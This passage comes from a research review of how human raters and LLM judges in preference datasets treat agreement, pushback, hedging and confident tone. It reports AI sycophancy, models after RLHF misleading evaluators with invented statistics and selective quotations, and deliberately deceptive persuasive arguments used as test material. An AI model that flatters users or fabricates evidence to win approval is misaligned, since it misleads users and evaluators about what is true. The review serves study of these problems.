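Agreement with the user's views was one of the strongest predictors that a response would win, and truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so a response that was ahead on one feature and level on the rest would win at most about 56% of the time. That is a weight of roughly 0.24. In the earlier model, *b* would then be no lower than about −0.24, close to the −0.27 of the rater in the worked example.

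The researchers refitted the regression six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time. They also hid features one at a time to see how much an unmeasured feature might distort the results. Agreement always stayed near the top, although authoritativeness sometimes ranked higher.

The regression uses one weight for agreement, whether the user was right or wrong, and GPT-4 must have misjudged the truthfulness of some responses. If users are mostly right, the response that agrees is usually also the correct one. Where GPT-4 failed to recognize it as correct, the regression would attribute some of the raters' preference for correctness to agreement. The result is good evidence against a strong preference for pushback among these workers, but it may overstate their preference for agreement.

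### Emotional support and accepted premises

Agreeing with a stated view is only one way to please a user. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for responses that protect a user's self-image, including when the user asks for advice on a question with no correct answer. They used GPT-4o to label three behaviors: validating the user's emotions, making indirect suggestions instead of giving clear guidance, and accepting the user's framing of the problem. They compared how often each behavior appeared in preferred and rejected responses.

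The comparison covered four datasets. Three supplied about 1,400 requests for personal advice: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSys and 99 from UltraFeedback. The researchers also drew 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback's scores come from a language model, so its small share of the requests is not evidence about people.

In the advice requests, 38% of preferred responses were emotionally validating, compared with 33% of rejected ones. Preferred responses were also more often indirect (58% versus 54%), which is closer to hedging than to agreement. In HH-RLHF, 5% of preferred responses and 4% of rejected ones were validating, while 47% and 41% were indirect. All four differences were statistically significant.

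Acceptance of the user's framing is the measure most relevant to pushback, because a response that doesn't accept the framing challenges the user's premise. Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference on this measure in either comparison. In HH-RLHF, though, the overall result averaged two large, opposite effects. In the "helpful" half of their sample, preferred responses accepted the framing 79% of the time and rejected responses 60%. In the "harmless" half, which is meant to teach models to avoid causing harm, the figures were 31% and 49%.

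In the harmless half, raters tended to prefer responses that stood up to the user, but Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the preferred responses were refusals. Preferring a refusal to dangerous help is a judgment about safety, and the user may not have claimed anything that could be right or wrong. Where safety was not the issue, raters tended to reject responses that challenged the user's premise.

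The comparison doesn't establish whether the responses should have challenged the users' premises. A user who asks how to cope with grief has usually framed the problem well, and raters should prefer the response that accepts that framing.

### Grading the claim as well as the response

Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta tried to solve this problem by judging the user's claim before judging the response to it. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three human preference datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 examples, with 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public site where users enter a prompt, see two responses, usually from different models, and vote for one. Community Alignment is a Meta dataset in which paid raters in five countries chose among four responses.

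A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, did the grading. It first labeled each claim as one of the seven kinds described earlier: valid, partially valid, invalid (the evidence refutes it), unsupported (existing evidence does not back it up), contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable (it concerns the user's own experience).

The grader also judged how open the user seemed to criticism and how much harm a mistake would cause. It then classified each response on a scale from 0 to 6: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission (leaving out a concern the response should have raised), implicit validation and explicit validation. Users made more than two claims per example on average, so the researchers sorted each example by its least valid claim.

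Their main measure, the agreeability margin, is the share of pairs in which the preferred response scored higher on this scale minus the share in which it scored lower. For Community Alignment, they paired each chosen response with each of the three alternatives, which gave 32,891 pairs.

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
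| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is slightly above 56%, the highest that Sharma and colleagues found for any single feature. We would expect a gap in this direction because their regression held other features constant and this comparison does not.

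The margin counts every difference on the scale equally, so a pair in which one response validates the user explicitly and the other does so implicitly counts as much as a pair in which one validates the user and the other flatly disagrees. A positive margin is therefore evidence that raters prefer agreement, but it could arise in a dataset with hardly any pushback.

### What happens when the user is right or wrong

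A concern for correctness alone should make the margin positive for valid claims and negative for invalid ones, while a taste for agreement should make both positive and a taste for pushback should make both negative. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report these margins for selected combinations of validity and subject:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
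| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
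| Unsupported, about the user themselves | too few | too few | −7.7% |

Raters in all three datasets favored agreement with valid factual claims. This rules out a preference for pushback strong enough to outweigh whether the user is right, but raters could still have a weaker one.

Invalid claims are more informative, and the datasets differ on them. Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, a larger margin than for any other kind of claim in the table. Concern for correctness cannot explain that preference unless the voters shared the users' mistakes. The margin was small and positive in HH-RLHF and slightly negative in Community Alignment.

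The −7.7% for unsupported self-descriptions is the clearest preference for less agreeable responses in the table. When a user claims a talent without evidence, a rater might prefer the more skeptical response because skepticism is warranted, or because they like skepticism. To tell these apart, we would need the same raters' margin for *valid* self-descriptions, which the table doesn't include.

Among Community Alignment's American raters, the margin for contested self-descriptions was −14.2%. This is the study's closest result to a preference for pushback, since agreeing with a contested claim isn't clearly a mistake. But it comes from only 267 pairs and is the most extreme of 16 results for these raters. The margin for unverifiable self-descriptions was +0.3% across 1,176 pairs, so these raters did not generally prefer responses that challenged people's accounts of themselves.

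Comparing rows of the table is risky because the claims differ in subject as well as validity, and a false moral claim differs from a true factual one in many ways that could affect a vote. The study's appendices allow some closer comparisons. Three hold constant how open the user seemed to criticism, and two hold the subject constant among Community Alignment's American raters. In the table below, the average of the two margins estimates raters' lean toward agreement regardless of validity, and half the difference estimates how much validity mattered.

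| Comparison | Valid claims | Invalid claims | Average | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, open users | +13.9 | +6.7 | +10.3 | +3.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, open users | +13.4 | −3.5 | +5.0 | +8.5 |
| Community Alignment, open users | +3.2 | +4.1 | +3.7 | −0.5 |
| Community Alignment (US), factual claims | +3.4 | +10.1 | +6.8 | −3.4 |
| Community Alignment (US), users' actions or work | −1.3 | +7.0 | +2.9 | −4.2 |

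Every average is positive, so none of these comparisons is evidence that raters prefer pushback. When users seemed open to criticism, Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement with valid claims and slightly favored disagreement with invalid ones. The large margin for agreement with invalid moral claims must therefore come mostly from other kinds of users or depend on the subject.

The American raters in the last two rows seem to have had a mild preference for agreement that didn't depend on whether the user was right. The preference looks stronger in the table when the user was wrong, but this may be partly due to chance, because the figure for invalid factual claims comes from 375 pairs and has a margin of error of at least seven points either way. Ties also affect the comparison. The two responses were equally agreeable in 80% of pairs when a factual claim was valid, presumably because most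 responses accepted it, but in only 52% when it was invalid. Among the pairs that were not tied, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time for valid claims and 60% for invalid ones.

### Strong challenges to valid claims

The most direct evidence on unwarranted pushback comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who had the grader separately flag every response that strongly challenged a valid claim. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response was flagged in 2.2% of pairs, and only the rejected response was flagged in 6.3%. The corresponding figures were 5.9% and 8.5% in HH-RLHF, and 1.1% and 1.7% in Community Alignment.

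When only one response wrongly contradicted the user, it won 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 41% in HH-RLHF and 39% in Community Alignment. Raters in all three datasets tended to vote against unwarranted pushback, but outside Chatbot Arena the margin was fairly narrow.

Could a taste for pushback explain why they weren't stricter? The study also counted inappropriate agreement, meaning a failure to challenge a claim that called for it. We can use this count to work out how often the response *without* that fault won. Treating it as the disagreeing response gives both of the win rates that the earlier model needs:

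| Dataset | Disagreement wins, user right | Disagreement wins, user wrong | *b* (taste for pushback) | *a* (weight on correctness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 26% | 45% | −0.63 | 0.42 |
| HH-RLHF | 41% | 42% | −0.34 | 0.02 |
| Community Alignment | 39% | 50% | −0.23 | 0.21 |

*b* is negative in every dataset, so the raters' tolerance for unwarranted pushback seems to come from responding weakly to correctness rather than from liking pushback. This is plausible for HH-RLHF, because Anthropic did not expect the dataset's workers to check many facts.

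The estimates are rough. Inappropriate agreement can involve contested or unverifiable claims as well as false ones, and the better response in such a pair may have been neutral rather than disagreeing. Flatly denying something true is also easier to notice than failing to mention a concern. If raters punished such denials more for that reason, the effect would appear in the model as a dislike of pushback.

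The "user wrong" column doesn't have that problem. Responses that avoided inappropriate agreement won less than half the time in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, even though the user was wrong. If raters had given correctness no weight, *b* would still have to be about −0.2 in Chatbot Arena and −0.3 in HH-RLHF to produce those results. Raters who shared the user's mistaken belief could also have produced them. In Community Alignment, these responses won almost exactly half the time, so the evidence for a negative *b* there depends on the comparison with valid claims.

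### Errors in the labels and differences between responses

All of these results depend on how a language model graded the claims and responses. On 299 responses that three of the researchers had labeled, the grader matched the majority on whether there was inappropriate agreement 92% of the time. In all 24 of its mistakes, the grader marked inappropriate agreement where most of the researchers had not. In a further test on 99 examples, where it also had to distinguish inappropriate agreement from inappropriate pushback, it matched expert labels 89% of the time.

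Deciding which of two responses is more agreeable was harder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues regraded many of the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict, which could be a tie, on only 54–61% of pairs. Their agreement beyond chance was between 0.29 and 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

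The overall margins still favored agreement with every grader. Depending on the grader, they ranged from +7.1% to +10.6% in HH-RLHF, from +8.6% to +10.2% in Chatbot Arena and from +1.5% to +3.4% in Community Alignment. Random errors would tend to shrink a margin toward zero, so the real lean toward agreement could be somewhat larger. But the regrading tested only each dataset's overall margin, and the breakdown by validity comes from a single grader. If language models share a misconception with users, they will label some false claims as valid, and a rater who preferred a response that corrected such a claim will appear to have rewarded unwarranted pushback.

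The validity label describes the user's claim, and the researchers did not separately measure the accuracy of everything in the response. Even when the user is right, a more agreeable response is not necessarily more accurate, because it may accept the claim and then give bad advice. A response that challenges a false claim may also do so for bad reasons.

The study also did not control for differences in length, style and general quality between the responses. This is a particular problem in Chatbot Arena, where the two responses usually come from different models. If the stronger models were also more agreeable, voters could have produced the positive margin just by picking the stronger model. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for more than 20 other features in their regression and still found a preference for agreement in HH-RLHF, but there is no equivalent analysis for the other two datasets.

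### Why the datasets differ

About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples involve factual claims, compared with 59% in Community Alignment, where 37% involve users' views of themselves. Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims than HH-RLHF and the largest share of users who seem closed to criticism. Raters favored agreement more strongly with these users. For valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin in favor of agreement was +21.8% when the user seemed closed to criticism and +13.4% when they seemed open to it.

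The stakes had no consistent effect. The margin was higher for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3% against 7.8%), lower in HH-RLHF (2.9% against 12.5%) and near zero for both in Community Alignment. Subject matter can't fully explain the differences between datasets, because Community Alignment's margin is much smaller than the others even for valid factual claims. Language makes little difference, as the margin was +0.7% when Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked only at Community Alignment's English examples.

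One suggestion is that the rater's role matters. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users who choose the response they like, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers played the part of a user. Community Alignment's raters may have given more weight to values when judging responses.

The instructions to those raters make this less convincing. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, raters had to rely "solely on your own opinion and personal preferences" and not consider what the company or anyone else might value. If people personally prefer agreement, these instructions should bring that out, yet Community Alignment has the smallest margin of the three.

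The way Meta collected the data suggests better explanations. Raters began with prompts that Meta had written in advance and only later wrote their own. In the first turn of those early conversations, the claim was not the rater's, so a response that disputed it did not contradict the rater. People in Amabile's experiment also judged criticism of somebody else's work. If this is the reason, the margin should be larger for prompts that raters wrote themselves, and researchers could check this in the existing data.

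The responses were also unusual. For the first turn of each conversation, a single Llama model wrote all four. One was its default answer, and it produced the other three together under a prompt designed to make them cover a wider range of values than ordinary sampling does. A rater with traditional views may have picked the most traditional response, whatever it implied about the user's claim. A preference for agreement would then affect the choice less, even if the same rater would have shown one on Chatbot Arena.

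These explanations affect what the small margin in Community Alignment implies for the pushback hypothesis. These raters may have valued honest disagreement more than others did, or they may just as easily have chosen on other grounds and paid little attention to whether the response agreed with the user.

Community Alignment could support a better test. Raters explained their choice in their own words for 44% of comparisons, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. Researchers could find cases where raters split between a response that challenged the user and one that agreed, then check whether those who chose the challenge mentioned honesty about as often when the user was right as when the user was wrong.

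## How raters treat hedging, confident tone and errors

An assistant can contradict someone flatly or with several caveats, and it can agree in either manner too. Suppose a user writes that lightning never strikes the same place twice, which is false:

| | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | "No. Lightning can hit a tall building many times a year." | "I'm not certain, but I think it can strike the same place more than once." |
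| Agrees | "Yes, that's right." | "That may well be true, though it could depend on the location." |

Raters often mark down answers that sound unsure or evasive. They also miss many factual errors, especially in confident text, so their votes can depend on tone when they should depend on correctness. Raters who like confident answers may choose a blunt correction for its tone, which will look like a preference for pushback. Those who dislike hedging may reject a timid correction and appear to prefer agreement.

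### Finding features without choosing them first

The broadest evidence on tone comes from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, who analyzed seven preference datasets. In their regression on Anthropic's data, Sharma and colleagues had started from a list of features that a language model suggested. Movva and colleagues extracted the features from the responses themselves, which allowed them to find preferences that nobody had thought to look for. Their method has four steps:

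1. An embedding model converts each response into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's vector from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from a set of 32 features, using only about four of them for a typical pair.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what separates the responses, such as "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results track the feature better than chance would.
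4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

In symbols, the autoencoder approximates the difference between the two vectors as a weighted sum:

v_A − v_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each *d* is a feature's direction, fixed across the dataset, and each *z* is that feature's strength in one pair. Training makes the two sides as close as possible while keeping most *z* values at zero. Because only a few features are available for each pair, the best match comes from features that capture contrasts found in many pairs, and people can usually name those.

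The features achieved about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, where some raters explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being judged, compared with 33% for inactive features picked at random. The method therefore seems to capture reasons raters themselves would give.

The study's effects are correlations, so a feature may win votes only because it accompanies something else that raters like. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness might have dominated those votes. The results therefore reflect raters' taste in tone and content, and can't show how raters treat a user who is plainly right or wrong.

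### Uncertain, definite and evasive answers

These are the features most relevant to hedging and disagreement, with the change in win rate in percentage points:

| Dataset | What the response does | Change |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
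| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Community Alignment | Frames things optimistically and leaves out criticism | +12 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

Each figure is the difference between a response's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature than the other response and when it has less. In an otherwise even contest, a change of −14 points means winning about 43% of the time instead of 57%. That is a log-odds of −0.28, so in HH-RLHF the penalty for sounding unsure is about as large as the reward for agreeing with the user, which was at most about 0.24 in Sharma and colleagues' regression.

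The HH-RLHF feature, though, covers both helpful replies that express uncertainty, such as "It's probably the thyroid, but a blood test would settle it," and unhelpful ones, such as "I'm not sure, what do you think?" Raters may have been punishing the unhelpful kind, which would be reasonable. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these votes could learn to avoid expressing uncertainty of any kind.

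In PRISM, people from 74 countries rated the responses of 21 models, often on subjects such as abortion and religion. They marked down definitive opinions, but marked down refusals to give an opinion even more. They also favored substantive information on abortion (+11) and a neutral, formal tone (+9). These raters seem to have wanted the assistant to engage with the subject without taking a side. If so, they would mark down both confident pushback and confident agreement on a contested question. The analysis doesn't separate definitive opinions that contradicted the rater's from those that matched.

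Reddit is the exception, and comes closest to showing a preference for pushback. To compare datasets, Movva and colleagues had a language model judge which response showed a given feature more strongly in 10,000 pairs from each. On Reddit, responses did better when they took a critical stance and emphasized harms and negative consequences, a stance the researchers describe as anti-sycophantic. In Community Alignment, the same feature lowered a response's chances of being chosen, which fits those raters' preference for optimism.

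Criticism doesn't have to be aimed at the user, however. If someone complains about a landlord, a reply that criticizes the landlord is both critical and agreeable. The Reddit data also consist of upvotes on comments that people wrote to each other, and most of the voters had not asked the question. Like the participants in Amabile's experiment, they were bystanders, who may enjoy a sharp reply that its recipient would not.

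A dataset can show whether raters prefer a trait only if the paired responses differ in that trait. PRISM's responses came from many models and varied in tone and in whether they answered at all. Community Alignment's responses varied mostly in topic and values, while their style stayed fairly constant. This supports one of the explanations for Community Alignment's small agreeability margin, that its raters were choosing between responses that differed in other ways.

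### Nuance without uncertainty

A second analysis of PRISM suggests that raters can dislike evasion and still appreciate a balanced answer. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) used 7,960 English conversations from PRISM in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*. After their opening message, participants saw up to four responses and scored each on a 100-point slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". A Google classifier estimated how likely each response was to show qualities such as compassion, respect, reasoning and nuance.

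Reasoning and nuance tended to occur together, so the researchers multiplied them into one variable, which was the strongest predictor of which response got the top score. By the paper's coefficient, a rise of 10 percentage points in this variable increased the odds of the top score by about 11%. The paper gives 18% because it divides the effect of a 100-point rise by ten, which ignores that odds compound. Compounded the same way as the 11% figure, the increase is about 8% for conversations on any subject, 14% for those about the participant's values and 16% for those on topics the participant considered controversial.

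Nuance here means presenting several points of view or adding useful context, which an assistant can do with complete confidence. For example, "Economists disagree about this, for two reasons" adds nuance without the uncertainty of "I'm not really sure." This would explain how PRISM raters could reward nuance while HH-RLHF raters penalized uncertainty. The analysis can't show how much nuance would help without good reasoning, because its variable is the product of the two.

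The effect was largest for controversial topics, where an assistant has the most opportunities to challenge the user. These raters might therefore reward a well-argued challenge for its argument. But participants who believed that AI should reflect their own values gave less weight to reasoning and nuance than others did. Rudeness did not clearly help. Responses that the classifier labeled toxic were more likely to get the top score on controversial topics, but they received lower scores on average across all conversations.

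### Earlier findings on caveats and admitted limits

Two studies from 2024 had already found that people mark down responses that sound unsure or admit they can't help. One of them, *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), studied about 5,200 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4-Turbo scored the responses on 29 properties, and the researchers used a regression much like Sharma and colleagues' to estimate how each property affected the vote. They fitted the regression separately for each kind of query, such as requests for advice, creative writing and questions containing a mistake.

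"Admits limits" was among the three properties voters liked least in all nine kinds of query that Li and colleagues highlight. The dislike was especially clear for unsafe requests and casual conversation. An assistant usually admits its limits when it is about to refuse or give a partial answer, so voters may have disliked the refusal or partial answer more than the admission.

When users had expressed an opinion, voters favored support for that opinion over any other property. When a query contained a mistake or bias, voters cared little about how well the response corrected it, whereas GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a judge, gave correction the most weight. This agrees with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' later results from the same site.

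In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked at wording alone. They distinguished *weakeners* such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's…", *strengtheners* such as "I'm 100% certain it's…", and plain statements. They searched for these phrases in four datasets used to train a public reward model, three of human judgments and one of synthetic pairs. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of rejected responses and 4.47% of preferred ones.

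Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected responses than in chosen ones (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text. Since raters disliked hedging as well as emphasis, a correction that simply states the facts should do better than one that hedges or insists it is right.

A reward model can turn a slight preference into a strong one. The public model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners (hedges) −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain statements and hedges implies a 99.7% chance that the plain version would be preferred, although people had shown only a mild preference for it. The test was artificial, because the model scored openings such as "I think it's" with no answer after them, and it had presumably seen few such responses in training.

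These findings count against the idea that raters reward whatever looks honest. An assistant gives up a chance to impress the user by admitting it doesn't know, just as it gives up a chance to please them by disagreeing. If raters were looking for signs of candor, they should give some credit for both, yet they regularly mark down the admission. One weakness in this argument is that "I don't know" leaves the user without an answer, while a good correction provides one. Raters might value candor in both cases and still vote against the less useful response.

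### Language models as judges of hedged wording

Some developers replace human raters with an LLM judge, a language model that grades responses, which may reward different qualities than people do. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026) examined preference data for models that describe images, which GPT-4V had rated. The preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones, and 1.85 times as many uses of "appears to be".

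That could mean only that better models hedge more, so the researchers also edited 96 responses by hand-written rules. They changed phrases like "there is" to "there appears to be" and added stock openings about the visual information in the image, but left the underlying claims alone. Three recent judges all gave the edited versions higher scores:

| Judge | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.38 | 2.58 |
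| Claude Opus 5 | 2.19 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.13 | 2.29 |

The experiment added hedges and stock openings together, so it can't show which raised the scores. Preferring hedges would also be partly defensible in this task, because models often describe objects that are not in the picture, and "there appears to be a bottle" is a smaller mistake than "there is a bottle" when there is no bottle. The judges' preference may not carry over to text, where Li and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo also ranked admitting limits near the bottom for creative writing and unclear requests.

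After Liang and colleagues trained a model on the GPT-4V labels, it used 2.3 times as many hedging expressions as before. An assistant that hedges its corrections may therefore have learned this from an LLM judge's labels, even if every human rater would have preferred a plain statement.

### Can raters tell who is right?

A rater can reward warranted pushback and punish the unwarranted kind only by noticing which is which. Li and colleagues estimated how often a response would win if it had fewer errors than its rival and matched it in every other respect:

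| Fewer errors of this kind | Human voters | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% |

Voters were indifferent to minor errors and nearly indifferent to moderate ones. Even a severe error counted only moderately against a response, since voters preferred the other response 62.9% of the time. That is a log-odds of about 0.53, close to the weight of 0.42 on correctness that Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figures implied for the same site.

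The comparison favors GPT-4-Turbo because the same model identified the errors, so its votes would naturally match its own findings. People may have noticed mistakes that it missed or disagreed about which ones were severe, so the human figures could be somewhat too low. The researchers checked a sample of the model's error reports and agreed with 85% of them, and it seems unlikely that errors in the labels alone could hide a strong concern for accuracy.

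#### Confident text hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether tone affects the errors that people notice. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts contained a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and persuasive, and others an instruction to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowdworkers then marked whether each text contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the texts themselves, to estimate the true rates. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported errors at these rates:

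| Instructed tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the texts became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Crowdworkers reported errors a little more than half as often as the researchers did in cautious texts, and less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, so a lack of access to the facts doesn't fully explain the gap. The researchers' percentages are rough because their sample had only about 60 texts in each of five writing styles.

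A different group of raters scored the texts' overall quality, and a third group scored their assertiveness. The two scores correlated strongly (0.68). This may simply be because better texts sound more assured, and Hosking and colleagues say they can't determine which causes which. The instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Here, as in HH-RLHF, a cautious tone often accompanied a failure to do the task.

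None of these texts answered a claim by the user, so the experiment did not involve pushback. But raters also have to judge the accuracy of corrections. If the same bias applies, an assertive correction would seem more accurate to them than a tentative one, and the same would be true of endorsements of the user's mistake.

#### Corrections against persuasive agreement

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that people use only a tenth of their brains, and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The test compared two responses, one that argued convincingly that the user was right and one that corrected the user and explained why.

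Five crowdworkers judged each pair of responses without looking anything up, making 1,330 comparisons in all. Sharma and colleagues found that they usually preferred the response that corrected the misconception, though their choices became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so hurt pride could not explain why some preferred the response that agreed. Those crowdworkers either believed the false argument or thought it was better written.

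The false arguments had an unfair advantage. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions of each argument and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so an ordinary sycophantic reply would be less persuasive. The researchers also caution that a few of the "misconceptions" may be true, in which case some of the raters' supposed mistakes were correct choices.

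Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2. This reward model was trained on a mixture of human and AI judgments. The test included bare denials, such as "I don't think that's right," which the crowdworkers never saw. The reward model scored the sycophantic argument above the bare denial for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic argument, and even for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic argument scored higher only 45% of the time.

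If disagreement alone had earned much credit in the judgments that trained this model, the bare denials should have done better. They were short and unhelpful, and two of the three versions were mildly hedged, so they were at a disadvantage for several reasons. Still, the difference between 95% and 45% suggests that the explanation did most of the work. (The 45% covers only the hardest misconceptions, so the improvement across all of them must have been larger.)

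The user was wrong in every one of these tests, so the results can't show whether raters value correctness or just like pushback. Finding out would also require tests in which the user is right and the AI gives a persuasive but false correction. The nearest evidence is Jones and colleagues' finding that a persuasive AI could often talk people out of a correct answer.

#### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

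Raters can miss more errors once a model has been trained on their approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after this training on two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to test it.

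The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on human judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

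After training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved of their output more often. In the first setup, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% before training to 58.5% after, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two options. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because evaluators earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for an incorrect one and used the full three minutes both times.

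The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with selective quotations or made-up evidence. One invented statistics that an evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people far less often, which suggests the imperfect reward was the cause.

These models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters, and they defended their own answers without contradicting anyone. But if raters approve of the result, a model could learn to invent evidence for a mistaken correction as easily as for a mistaken endorsement.

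### How confidence affects a vote the rater cannot check

The earlier model had a weight *a* on correctness and a taste for pushback *b*. Adding a third term, *c*, for confident tone shows how these effects combine. Let *t* be 1 if the disagreeing response sounds more confident than the agreeing one, −1 if it sounds less confident and 0 if they sound the same. The log-odds that the disagreeing response wins are then:

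- user wrong: *b* + *a* + *ct*
- user right: *b* − *a* + *ct*

For a rater who can't tell who is right, *a* is zero and the two lines are identical. The vote then depends on stance and tone alone. The HH-RLHF figures above supply rough values for both: −0.24 for *b*, at the lowest, and about 0.28 for *c*. The second and third rows below add the weight of 0.53 that Chatbot Arena's voters gave to severe errors. The percentages are the disagreeing response's chances of winning:

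| | Disagreement more confident | Same tone | Disagreement more hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater can't tell who is right | 51% | 44% | 37% |
| Rater sees that the user is wrong | 64% | 57% | 50% |
| Rater sees that the user is right | 38% | 32% | 26% |

These examples are illustrative, since the values come from different analyses and the uncertainty feature included evasive replies. But they show how tone could hide a rater's preference for agreement. The rater in the first row prefers agreement, yet is equally likely to choose a confident correction or a hedged endorsement. Researchers who recorded only whether each response agreed would conclude that the rater had no preference. If confidence mattered twice as much, the same rater would choose the correction 58% of the time and would seem to like pushback.

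Hedging can equally make raters seem to favor agreement more than they do. Assistants often soften their corrections with phrases such as "you may want to double-check that". When the agreeing response is plain and confident, a dislike of hedging lowers the correction's chance of being preferred from 44% to 37%, and the whole shortfall from 50% looks like a preference for agreement. This could explain some of the bias toward agreement that researchers have measured in preference data. Sharma and colleagues' regression is less exposed to the problem than a simple comparison of win rates, because it adjusted for authoritativeness, among other features.

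*c* could also be positive even if raters don't prefer confidence itself. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were trying to find errors and missed more of them in assertive text. Raters who care only about accuracy could likewise vote for confident pushback against a correct user because they believe it. They would be rewarding unwarranted disagreement without treating disagreement as a sign of honesty, and they would reward confident agreement with a false claim for the same reason.

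## How ratings and grading rubrics shape a model's readiness to disagree

A slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the finished model, because training repeatedly reinforces whatever scores higher. But the example answers a model imitates, the models that wrote its training data and the criteria its developers write down can also change how readily it disagrees, even without human ratings. When OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings in 2025, ChatGPT became too agreeable. Some users have since complained of too much disagreement, but no evidence so far connects this to human ratings.

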